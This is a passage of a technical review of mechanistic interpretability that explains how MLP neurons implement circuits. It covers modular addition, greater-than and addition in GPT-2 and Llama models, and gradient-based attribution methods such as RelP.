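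Such entries arise because the model can't set each one independently. Its 4,096 tokens share a residual stream with 256 dimensions, so a change that raises one useful entry also changes others. The study calls the useless or harmful entries interference weights. Neurons read from and write to the same stream, so their tables should contain interference weights too.

The study replaces the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to imitate it, because single neurons are often polysemantic. One hidden unit of the transcoder activates strongly only on newline tokens, yet its input weight for newlines is small. Its largest positive weights are for token positions, but these have little effect because the opposite contributions from the direct path and the attention path add up to a nearly constant value. The weights for either path alone would suggest that the unit detects positions.

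Writing out all the tables turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), but left about 99 million. Deciding which weights to keep requires measuring how much each one changes the output on real text. For a neuron in a circuit, that means checking whether the input token occurs, whether the head attends to it, and whether the output token is ever a plausible prediction.

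### Neurons in deeper models

In a deeper model, a neuron also reads what earlier MLP layers wrote. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write the input of a neuron in any layer as

z = (Σ_s c_s ⟨w, u_s⟩) / Z + b

The sum runs over the embeddings, biases, attention outputs and all neurons in earlier layers. Each source s has activation c_s and writes the vector u_s. The neuron's input weights are w, Z is the layer normalisation divisor, and b is a constant.

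For a given text, this sum is exact. But an earlier neuron's activation c_s is the result of a nonlinear function, so the linear expansion can't continue through that neuron to the tokens. The sum also has many terms. The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large comes after 31 MLP layers of 5,120 neurons each, so its input includes contributions from 158,720 earlier neurons.

To find the important ones, Knittel and Pfister rank each source by how much its contribution varies across texts:

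relevance = ⟨w, u_s⟩² × Var(c_s / Z)

For example, a source with a dot product of 0.4 and a variance of 0.25 scores 0.04. One with a dot product of 0.1 and a variance of 1 scores 0.01, although its activation varies more. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, keeping a small set of high-ranking sources and replacing the rest with their averages largely preserved a neuron's activation. Doing this for all layers at once also left the models' prediction error largely unchanged, unless the researchers removed too many connections.

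This is a practical way to shorten the list, but a ranking based on general text may miss a source that matters only for one task. For a particular circuit, it makes sense to also calculate the variances on the task's own sentences. The score treats each source separately, so two sources that cancel each other, like the position weights in the newline example, could both rank highly.

A short list of sources still isn't an explanation unless we know what those sources respond to, and most of them are other neurons. GPT-2 Large has 184,320 neurons. The GLUScope website shows only a small selection of OLMo-7B's neurons because, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, nobody could look at them all. In a large model, a researcher therefore has to find the neurons that matter for a behaviour before reading their weights.

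## Working out what the neurons of an arithmetic circuit compute

Arithmetic is where researchers have come closest to explaining an MLP layer neuron by neuron. An addition problem depends on only two numbers, so researchers can run the model on every pair, record each neuron's activation and look for a formula that predicts it. In a small network trained only to add, such formulas describe most of the neurons in the layer. In language models, researchers have found neurons that matter for arithmetic and described what those neurons respond to, but have explained less about how they produce the answer.

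### Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7, because 120 − 113 = 7. The model has four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and it outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers.

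The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorised these, and began to answer the remaining pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, eventually reaching close to 100% accuracy on them. The trained MLP therefore can't be a list of memorised sums. Accuracy stayed the same when the researchers removed the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP, so nearly all of the answer passes through the MLP.

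The model treats each number as a position on a circle:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113, and does the same for b. The model uses five values of k, its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values into cos(w_k(a + b)), which equals the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines, and into the corresponding sine, which is also a sum of products.
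3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c). Since cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed weights, this step is linear.
4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies. At the right answer, all five equal 1.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. On frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores cos(2π × 112/113), or 0.998. On frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.99, so the sum over frequencies rules it out.

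Step 2 needs products, and a linear layer can't multiply its inputs together. Squaring their sum would produce one, because (x + y)² contains the term 2xy. ReLU bends at zero, so its output for a sum of two waves also contains products of those waves. Two of the attention heads form products as well, because their attention weights vary with the input numbers and multiply the values the heads move.

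#### Fitting a formula to each neuron

Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activations with a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. Each polynomial uses about a dozen coefficients to approximate 12,769 activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the polynomial explained more than 85% of the variance.

The 433 neurons fall into groups by frequency. For the 44 neurons in the frequency 14 group, the weights from the neurons to the answers contain almost nothing except the sine and cosine at that frequency. Summing the MLP's activations, weighted by the cosine part of these output weights, gives 44.6 times the product of the two numbers' cosines at that frequency, minus 43.6 times the product of their sines. The two coefficients are nearly equal, so the sum is close to 44.1 cos(w_14(a + b)), which alone explains 93.2% of its variance. Across all ten such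 sums (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the variance explained ranges from 93.2% to 98.2%.

The researchers then replaced parts of the model with what their account predicts:

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 neurons replaced by their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neurons restricted to the terms for cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
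| Only the ten directions used by the output weights kept | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Those ten directions removed | 5.27 |

The last result is the most informative, because a model that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of only 4.73. The improvements in the third and fourth rows matter less than their size suggests, since the loss was already very close to zero, but they do indicate that the model doesn't need whatever else the neurons write.

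The test on 433 neurons left the other 79 at their original activations, so it doesn't establish what those 79 do. The test on the ten directions covers all 512 neurons, and it shows that anything useful in the 79 must also reach the answer along those directions.

A larger gap is that even when a formula fits a neuron's activations, it doesn't explain why hundreds of ReLUs, each producing an imperfect wave, add up to an accurate cosine. Running the model on every input pair could confirm that they do, but that amounts to writing out the layer's lookup table.

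The circuit a network learns also varies with its architecture and training settings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers, but about n/2 in one-layer networks without attention, where n is the modulus.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the ReLU neurons perform modular addition. They studied transformers whose heads give every token a fixed attention weight of ½, so only the MLP can combine the two numbers nonlinearly. Their main model has 512 neurons and adds every pair of numbers correctly modulo 59. Models of this type use an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues (2023) had named "pizza".

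Fixed attention means that the MLP receives the average of two points on a circle. If k now stands for a frequency multiplied by 2π/59, this midpoint is

cos(k(a − b)/2) × (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2)).

The direction of the MLP's input gives half the sum, so the MLP has to double the angle. For example, if the two numbers are at 40° and 100°, their midpoint is at 70°, and doubling gives 140°, which is the position of the sum. When the numbers are more than half a circle apart, the cosine of half their difference is negative, and the input points opposite the midpoint. Doubling still works, because 250° doubled is 500°, which is 140° plus a full turn. A linear map couldn't do this, since it sends opposite inputs to opposite outputs, and here they must give the same output. Zhong and colleagues had run every input and confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle, but they had not explained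 how.

#### The identity

The weights of the trained model suggested the explanation. For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance of the input to the ReLU, and the same frequency dominates the neuron's output weights. Each neuron i also has an input phase φ_i, which sets the direction of the midpoint that activates it most. The phase of its output weights is almost exactly twice as large. Apart from the length of the midpoint and an overall weight, the neuron therefore adds

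ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ_i)] × cos(kc + 2φ_i)

to the logit of answer c. If there were infinitely many neurons with phases spread evenly around the circle, their sum would be an integral, and that integral has an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the cosine that picks out the correct answer. The identity follows from substituting θ = k(a + b)/2 + φ, which turns the second factor into cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)). This splits into cos(2θ) cos(k(a + b − c)) + sin(2θ) sin(k(a + b − c)). ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin(2θ) changes sign, so the sine part cancels over a full circle. This leaves cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3. The result is the same when the midpoint points the opposite way.

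The model has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area under this curve with rectangles, one per neuron. The neuron's phase gives the rectangle's position along the axis, the value of the expression above gives the height, and the neuron's overall weight gives the width.

A few dozen neurons together double an angle quite accurately, although no single neuron does. If a frequency had eight neurons of equal weight with evenly spaced phases, the right answer's logit would vary between 0.60 and 0.79 depending on the input, while the exact value is 0.67. With 16 neurons, it would stay between 0.65 and 0.69.

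#### The error bound

In one of two tests of the account, Yip and colleagues ran all inputs and measured how far the neurons' sum was from the integral. For the main model's four frequencies, the error was 3–5% of the integral's average size.

Second, they calculated from the weights alone how large the error could possibly be. The slope of the curve is at most 2, so at a distance d from the point where a rectangle touches it, the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by no more than 2d. Adding this up over all rectangles, and allowing for output phases ψ_i that aren't exactly double, gives

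error ≤ 2 Σ_i ∫_{box i} |x − φ_i| dx + Σ_i w_i |ψ_i − 2φ_i|,

where box i is the stretch of the axis that rectangle i covers and w_i is its width. The bound came to 48–70% of the integral's size, depending on the frequency. That is far above the true error, but below the 100% error of an account that predicts an output of zero.

The researchers wanted a bound of this kind because the amount of computation needed to establish it measures how much an explanation compresses. Running all 3,481 pairs through the MLP takes on the order of 3,481 × 512 × 128 operations, or about 228 million, while a check that goes through the weights once takes on the order of 69,000. If an explanation of an MLP doesn't reduce the computation needed to check the layer's behaviour, it leaves the layer's parameters as unexplained as before.

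These percentages apply to only part of the ReLU. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 part integrates to zero, so Yip and colleagues stored its contribution as a table and bounded the |x|/2 part. At one of the four frequencies, even their tightest bound for the whole ReLU was no smaller than the error of predicting zero.

#### What the integral leaves unexplained

The bound is loose partly because the phases are unevenly spaced. For frequency 12, the spacing between neighbouring phases averages 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, about as expected for random phases. Rectangles therefore overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Some of these errors cancel, but the researchers found no efficient way to calculate how much.

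The logits also fit the account less well than they should. If the midpoint is short, the pizza algorithm should give weak logits, in proportion to |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. A formula with this factor explains 86% of the variance in the logits, but the simpler formula without it, which Nanda and colleagues had used for their model, explains 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. By their calculation, this wave contributes

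−(π/2) cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)),

which is most helpful when the midpoint is shortest. But the calculation applies ReLU to the second wave by itself, while the neuron applies ReLU to the sum of both waves. It gives a plausible reason why the second wave helps, and is less exact than the account of the main one.

The researchers trained 151 models with different random seeds to see how often the pattern occurs. In 100 of them, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output weights, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons failed to match. Among the 100, the approximation errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The integral therefore describes most of these models, but all of them have fixed attention. In the model that Nanda and colleagues studied, some heads form products before the MLP, so the identity doesn't directly explain that model's 433 neurons.

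### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Pretrained language models are harder to explain, because their neurons also serve other tasks and nobody chose the training examples to suit the analysis. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. They scored the model by the total probability of two-digit years after the start year, minus the total probability of the rest. Over 10,000 sentences, the average score was 81.7%.

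The circuit was found by path patching with sentences in which the start year ended in "01". A component that normally raises the years after 32 will then raise almost every year, including wrong ones, and the score will fall. Working backwards from the output identified four MLP layers (8 to 11) and seven attention heads.

The heads attend from the end of the sentence to the start year, 32, and their output raises the logit of that same year. It carries no information about which years are greater. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the years after 32, while MLP 11 mainly raises those of roughly the next 50 years, perhaps because few wars or dynasties last longer. MLP 8 acts mostly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the output lowered the score by 14%, compared with 39% for its routes through other MLPs. For MLP 10, the drop was 56% for the direct route and 16% for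 the routes through other MLPs.

When everything outside these paths received the "01" sentence, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When only these paths received it, the score was −36.6%. Unlike the 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit, this result depends on identifying the right MLP layers at the end of the sentence. But the heads still received normal input, including the output of earlier MLP layers.

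#### Dividing MLP 10 into neurons

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons. Hanna and colleagues patched each neuron's direct contribution to the output and found that most had almost no effect. For each of the neurons with the largest effects, they multiplied its activation for each start year by its effect on the logit of each possible end year. This gives a grid of how much the neuron raises or lowers each end year's logit for each start year.

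No single neuron can produce the right grid. Its output weights favour certain years, and its activation only scales or reverses this preference, whereas the correct cutoff moves with the start year. Several neurons together can move the cutoff. Suppose the only years are 10, 20, 30 and 40:

- Neuron A is active for every start year. It lowers year 10 by 1 and raises the others by 1.
- Neuron B is active for start years 20 and 30, and lowers year 20 by 2.
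- Neuron C is active only for start year 30, and lowers year 30 by 2.

For start year 20, A and B add up to −1, −1, +1 and +1. For start year 30, adding C gives −1, −1, −1 and +1. Both cutoffs are correct, although none of the three neurons compares two years.

In GPT-2 small, the ten most important neurons of MLP 10, about 0.3% of the layer, together produced an imperfect greater-than grid, and adding more neurons made the cutoff sharper. These ten neurons show the layer's main effect, but the circuit also relies on the other late MLPs, whose computation is spread across neurons in a similar way.

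#### What remains unknown

Hanna and colleagues didn't find out what determines each neuron's activation. In the residual stream entering the MLPs, the start years lie in order along a curve, so the neurons could respond to a year's place on that curve. But ablating the dimensions that contain the curve changed the score little, and removing all linearly decodable information about the start year from the heads' output only lowered the score from 81.7% to 64.7%. The ordering may therefore have little to do with how the model solves the task.

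The results also don't rule out a lookup table. The test sentences contain only 97 start years, and GPT-2 could have learned a list of later years for each. In modular addition, one can test the model on pairs it has never seen, but GPT-2 has surely seen every two-digit number. Other prompts give mixed evidence:

- For "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", the circuit recovers 98.8% of the full model's performance, and for a similar sentence about a range of prices, 88.9%.
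- For a rising list of years it recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% after adding MLP 7 and two more heads.
- For "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts later years.
- For "1732 is smaller than 17", it simply repeats 32.

Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The circuit works in several contexts, but this could be because its attention heads direct different sentences to the same memorised table.

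### Partial rules in larger models

Larger models can add two-digit numbers reliably. According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), they do so with what its subtitle calls a "bag of heuristics". On this view, each important neuron follows a rule that narrows down the answer without determining it. For 36 + 59, one neuron might make every answer ending in 5 more likely, and another might do the same for every answer from 90 to 99, so only 95 gets support from both.

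In Llama 3 8B, about 1% of the neurons in the first MLP are enough for the arithmetic circuit to reach high faithfulness, and the middle and late MLPs are similarly sparse. No important head moves information between the two numbers before the first MLP, so researchers can study that MLP's neurons on single number tokens. These neurons respond to recognisable patterns in the numbers, which neurons in later layers can use to build more complex rules.

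Arora and colleagues found neurons of this kind in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99. For each neuron, they tested how well its attribution score on a problem predicted some property of the sum. One neuron in layer 21 tracks the ones digit, and one in layer 28 tracks the tens digit. Arora and colleagues credit *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* with finding the same features earlier, and used attribution to check that the neurons contribute to the output. Other researchers had found similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a learned dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that transcoders and neurons often reflect the same behaviours.

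*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a different description, which again treats numbers as waves. It fits functions to the inputs of neurons in GPT-J, an older open model. In this account, numbers lie on a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. MLP layers 14–18 build the helix for a + b from those for a and b, and layers 19–27 write the answer to the logits. The study concentrates on GPT-J because its neurons aren't gated and are easier to interpret, even though it solves only 80.5% of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B solves 98.0%.

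The two descriptions can both fit the same neuron. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a partial rule, and its activation is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers. The disagreement is about whether the neurons form an organised system. If they are a loose collection of rules, one has to describe each separately, but if they are parts of a few waves, knowing a neuron's wave should predict both its activation on new sums and what it writes to the residual stream.

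### The 28 addition neurons of Llama 3.1 8B

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a system. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary addition problems. For the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The researchers had expected it to move around a circle of 12 months.

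#### Finding the layer

To find where the addition happens, the researchers looked for a few directions in the residual stream that hold one piece of information, such as the starting month. If the directions are right, copying only that part of the vector from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should change the answer to December. At the last token, this worked almost every time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, while copying the answer itself worked nearly always. The MLP in layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

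Another experiment showed that the circuit produces an ordinary number. The researchers copied the answer's directions from "six months after August" into an addition problem, and the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all such tests with months, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never output a month.

#### Choosing and describing the neurons

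To choose neurons, Feucht and colleagues scored each one in layer 18 from 0 to 1 by how much of its output vector lies along the directions that hold the sum. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4 for addition. All but one of the neurons they found in the same way for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

The average activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls regularly as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period write to the same plane in the residual stream, where the angle represents the remainder after dividing the sum by that period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector at the angle for remainder 2, as do the outputs of the period-20 neurons in their own plane. Together with the remainders for the longer periods, these identify the sum as 22. As in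 the greater-than circuit, the answer comes from the combined outputs of several neurons, but here one can describe what each group contributes.

Short periods help separate the right answer from neighbouring sums. Neighbouring sums are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but 180° apart on the circle with period 2. When the researchers set the two neurons with period 2 to zero, some of the probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

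The neurons' gates help them combine the two numbers. Each neuron multiplies two readings, one of which is its gate. When the question is about hours, each reading in 17 of the 28 neurons depends mainly on one of the inputs. For example, one neuron's gate is active when the hour is a multiple of 5, and its other reading responds when the number of hours to add is 1 more than a multiple of 5. In ordinary addition problems, both readings of every neuron depend on both numbers, so this explanation applies less directly.

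#### How much the 28 neurons account for

The researchers either set the 28 neurons to zero or kept them and set every other neuron in layer 18 to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for numbers to be added of up to one full cycle, and for ordinary addition with numbers from 1 to 100:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
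| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |

These are large effects for so few neurons. However, all other layers kept working in both tests, so 86.4% measures how well the 28 neurons can replace their own layer and doesn't mean they can add by themselves. Accuracy without them stays far above chance, so other neurons or layers must supply part of the answer.

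Most of the new errors in the second column for addition occur when both numbers are large. Feucht and colleagues conclude that they probably missed some neurons with long periods, because they set the threshold of 0.4 by eye. When the question about hours was reworded to ask about the time of a flight, the intact model got 39.5% right. It got 20.3% right with only the 28 neurons kept and 23.0% with only those neurons removed, so for that wording the rest of layer 18 matters at least as much as they do.

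The researchers also tried to change answers by rotating the vector in each plane to the angle for another number. On average this worked for all four tasks, but only after they made the waves ten times as large, and it failed on some prompts, such as "Three months after January". They didn't study how later layers turn 14 into February, a step where the model often goes wrong. For months questions it answered incorrectly, copying the sum into an addition problem still produced the right number in 63% of cases.

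### A procedure for explaining the neurons

These studies share a procedure that one can apply to other circuits:

1. Sweep the inputs. Run the model on every combination of the values that matter, keep the wording fixed, and record the neurons' activations at the token position where the circuit uses them. Two numbers below 100 need 10,000 runs.
2. Choose the neurons. In a small model one can take them all. In a large one, Hanna and colleagues ranked neurons by their causal effect, Arora and colleagues by attribution, and Feucht and colleagues by what they write.
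3. Plot each neuron's activation on a grid with one input on each axis. Stripes parallel to an axis mean that the neuron responds to only one of the numbers, and diagonal stripes mean that it responds to their sum or difference. For gated neurons, plot the two readings separately before multiplying them.
4. Fit a function with few coefficients, and check it on combinations left out of the fit.
5. Replace the neuron's activation with the fitted value and measure the score again. Compare this with the score after ablating the neuron. Then replace all the chosen neurons at once, because errors that are harmless one at a time may add up.
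6. Ablate the neurons that the function doesn't fit, to find out how much the remaining part of the layer matters.

The fourth step can fail if researchers choose the wrong family of functions. Models trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested that their algorithm was harder to interpret than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis. The non-zero numbers modulo a prime are all powers of the same number, and multiplying two of them adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers sorted the numbers by exponent, the embedding used few frequencies and the neurons again fell into clear groups. A poor fit is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has no simple description.

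Researchers most often leave out the fifth step, replacing neurons with their fitted formulas. Nanda and colleagues did this, but the studies of greater-than and of the 28 addition neurons only patched, removed or kept whole neurons. Those studies show that the neurons matter and that their activations follow a regular pattern, but not that the model uses the regular part of the activation. For the 28 neurons, one could test this by replacing each activation with a wave fitted to the sum and measuring accuracy again.

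#### Why arithmetic suits this procedure

Arithmetic makes almost every step easier. The inputs are few enough to list, and many numbers are single tokens, so researchers can plot a neuron's activations on a small grid with the input numbers on its axes. Numbers also have a natural order, which makes patterns visible. A grid of the athletes in *Fact Finding* would look different for each ordering of the names, with no obvious ordering to choose.

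Researchers also know in advance which intermediate results could be useful, such as remainders, digits and ranges, so they can test for them. Many sums share these properties, so a network trained on some pairs of numbers can use them on the rest, which it can't do with facts that it has to memorise one by one.

These descriptions hold only for the inputs in the sweep. A neuron whose activation follows a clean wave over 10,000 sums may respond to something unrelated in ordinary text. This is often acceptable in a circuit analysis because the claim is about one task, but using the neuron's label to explain another task requires a new test.

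Researchers can also use the sweep on tasks without numbers by varying a few properties of the input instead. In the indirect-object task, they could vary which two names appear, which comes first and which is repeated, and record the activations of the neurons between the duplicate token heads and the name movers. They would then fit each neuron's activation with one term for each property and one for each combination of properties. A neuron that can be fitted with only the term for the position of the repeated name would be passing on a signal that the heads already carry, but if the fit requires a combination term, the neuron would be computing something that the head-only diagram leaves out.

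## Tracing a circuit from neuron to neuron across layers

The arithmetic studies mostly looked inside one layer at a time. A behaviour that takes several steps uses neurons in many layers, and explaining it requires finding those neurons and working out which ones feed which. Doing this by ablation is slow. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 MLP layers of 14,336 neurons each, so a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million combinations of neuron and token position, and each would need its own run. Arora and colleagues instead estimate the effects of all the neurons from gradients, using one backward pass through the model. They found much smaller neuron circuits than earlier studies had, mainly because they measured at a different point in the MLP and corrected the gradients.

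### Measuring before the second linear map

Earlier studies that compared neurons with learned dictionaries usually scored the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, after the second linear map. In Llama 3.1 8B that vector has 4,096 entries, and a single neuron typically adds to nearly all of them. A circuit made of output entries may therefore need thousands of nodes to keep one neuron's contribution.

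The output entries also have no special meaning. One could rotate the residual stream, adjust the surrounding weight matrices to match, and get a model with the same predictions but different entries. The neurons can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Researchers call a set of coordinates like the neurons a privileged basis.

When Arora and colleagues scored neurons instead of output entries, their circuits became about 100 times smaller for the same performance. The neuron scores were more extreme, so fewer nodes could account for the same total effect. They were also spread more evenly across layers, whereas the highest-scoring output entries were concentrated in the last two layers.

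### Integrated gradients

The simplest gradient estimate, attribution patching, compares an original input x with a counterfactual x′, such as the same sentence with a singular subject instead of a plural one. For a neuron with activation v and a metric m, such as the logit difference, the score is

(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v.

This assumes that the slope at the original activation holds all the way to the counterfactual one. Integrated gradients replaces that single slope with the average slope along the way:

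IG(v) = Δv × ∫ ∂m/∂v at [v(x′) + αΔv] dα, for α from 0 to 1, where Δv = v(x) − v(x′).

If only v changes, the integral equals the exact change in the metric. Arora and colleagues approximated it with ten points, which takes ten backward passes. The method has several versions. The original gradually moves the model's inputs from one text to the other, while the version used here to score neurons moves the activations instead.

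Even an exact score for each neuron wouldn't guarantee a good circuit, because a faithfulness test ablates many neurons at once.

### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) kept the speed of attribution patching but changed how the backward pass treats the model's nonlinear parts. The name is short for "relevance patching", after layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach at about the same time, adopted the name, and were the first to apply it to single MLP neurons and the connections between them.

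The score is

RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v, with the gradient taken in a replacement model.

The replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the input in question. The two differ only in the backward pass, where the replacement model follows these rules:

| Operation | Normal computation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divide the residual vector by a scale that depends on it | Treat the scale as a constant |
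| SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's MLPs | x × σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function | Treat σ(x) as a constant |
| Attention | Add up vectors from earlier positions, weighted by the attention pattern | Treat the attention pattern as a constant |
| Product of the two readings in a gated MLP | Multiply one reading by the other | Halve the gradient |

#### One neuron worked through

If a neuron's input is 2, and we ignore its second reading for now, SiLU returns 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, where 0.88 is the sigmoid of 2. RelP treats 0.88 as a fixed slope, and multiplying it by the input recovers 1.76. The true slope of SiLU at 2 is 1.09, because the sigmoid also rises with the input. Multiplying this slope by the input gives 2.18, which is 24% too high. Integrated gradients with ten steps from zero gives 1.82.

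Now suppose the input of 2 is the sum of 3 from one path and −1 from another. RelP assigns them 2.64 and −0.88, which again add up to 1.76. Path expansion couldn't split the output this way, because no path has a fixed share of a nonlinear function's output. RelP can because it fixes the slope for a single input, so the shares change from text to text.

The shares also don't predict exactly what an ablation would do. Removing the first path leaves an input of −1, for which SiLU returns −0.27, so the output falls by 2.03, not 2.64. Removing the second path raises the output by 1.10, not 0.88. RelP divides up the neuron's output on this input, but testing whether that output would change in proportion if a path were removed still requires an intervention.

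The halving rule handles the second reading, which multiplies the 1.76. If that reading is 3, the neuron's activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.28. The usual method multiplies each factor by its gradient, which credits the full 5.28 to both factors, for a total of about 10.57. A path through three gated MLPs would then get eight times the credit it should. Halving gives each factor 2.64 and restores the correct total. The equal split is a convention, since removing either factor would remove the whole activation.

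With all four rules, the contributions of the residual stream at any one layer, summed over its dimensions and token positions, equal the logit being explained. The scores of neurons in different layers don't sum to the logit, because an early neuron's score includes what it contributes through later neurons.

#### Tests on the indirect-object task

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with actual patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences, in which the two names swap roles. They tested eight models, including three sizes of GPT-2, and measured how closely the estimated effects of whole components correlated with the real ones. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for plain attribution patching, which makes its scores useless, and 0.956 for RelP.

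RelP noticeably improved the scores for the first MLP in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching does badly on this layer because its linear estimate is unreliable when almost everything later depends on the layer's output. This fits the layer's unusual role as a kind of extended embedding. RelP helped less with attention outputs than with MLP outputs.

Arora and colleagues also ran the indirect-object task, but on Llama 3.1, as part of a public benchmark for finding circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. RelP scored 0.01, and random choices scored 0.74. However, three older gradient methods also scored 0.01, and one that uses plain gradients tied with RelP at 0.08 on the average of all five tasks. The correction seems to matter less when the nodes are large components.

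Neither study divides the MLP layers of the indirect-object circuit into neurons. The results support using RelP on GPT-2 small, but they don't show what the later MLP layers do in that task.

### Subject-verb agreement

The main test of neuron circuits asks Llama 3.1 8B for a verb that agrees with its subject. It has four kinds of sentence, which Marks and colleagues had also used:

| Structure | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
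|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each kind, Arora and colleagues calculated scores on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They built circuits of increasing size by adding the highest-scoring neurons first, and tested them on 40 other pairs. They set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation.

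With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, less than 0.01% of the neurons across all positions in a five-token sentence. Circuits found with integrated gradients required more neurons and were somewhat larger than those built from a sparse autoencoder (a learned dictionary for a model's activations), but RelP closed this gap in size.

The nodes in this test are only MLP neurons, and the attention heads keep running, which is the reverse of the original indirect-object test. Because the heads also run in the baseline, where every neuron is ablated, the score measures how much of the MLPs' contribution the chosen neurons preserve. It can't show which heads carry the subject's number to the verb.

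Researchers often can't write a matching counterfactual for every sentence, so Arora and colleagues repeated the test with only the original sentences, replacing v(x′) with zero. Circuits made of neurons were still much smaller than those made of MLP output entries, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. These rankings held for both mean and zero ablation, although the choice of ablation can change a circuit's score considerably. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neuron circuits were also much smaller than those made of MLP output entries, by a factor of about 100 in the 2-billion-parameter model.

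#### What the neurons respond to

The researchers examined a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", the neurons are mostly in middle layers and relate to the number of a noun. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model must predict the verb, the neurons are mostly in late layers and relate to the verb's number. One in layer 29 responds just before forms of "be" in several languages.

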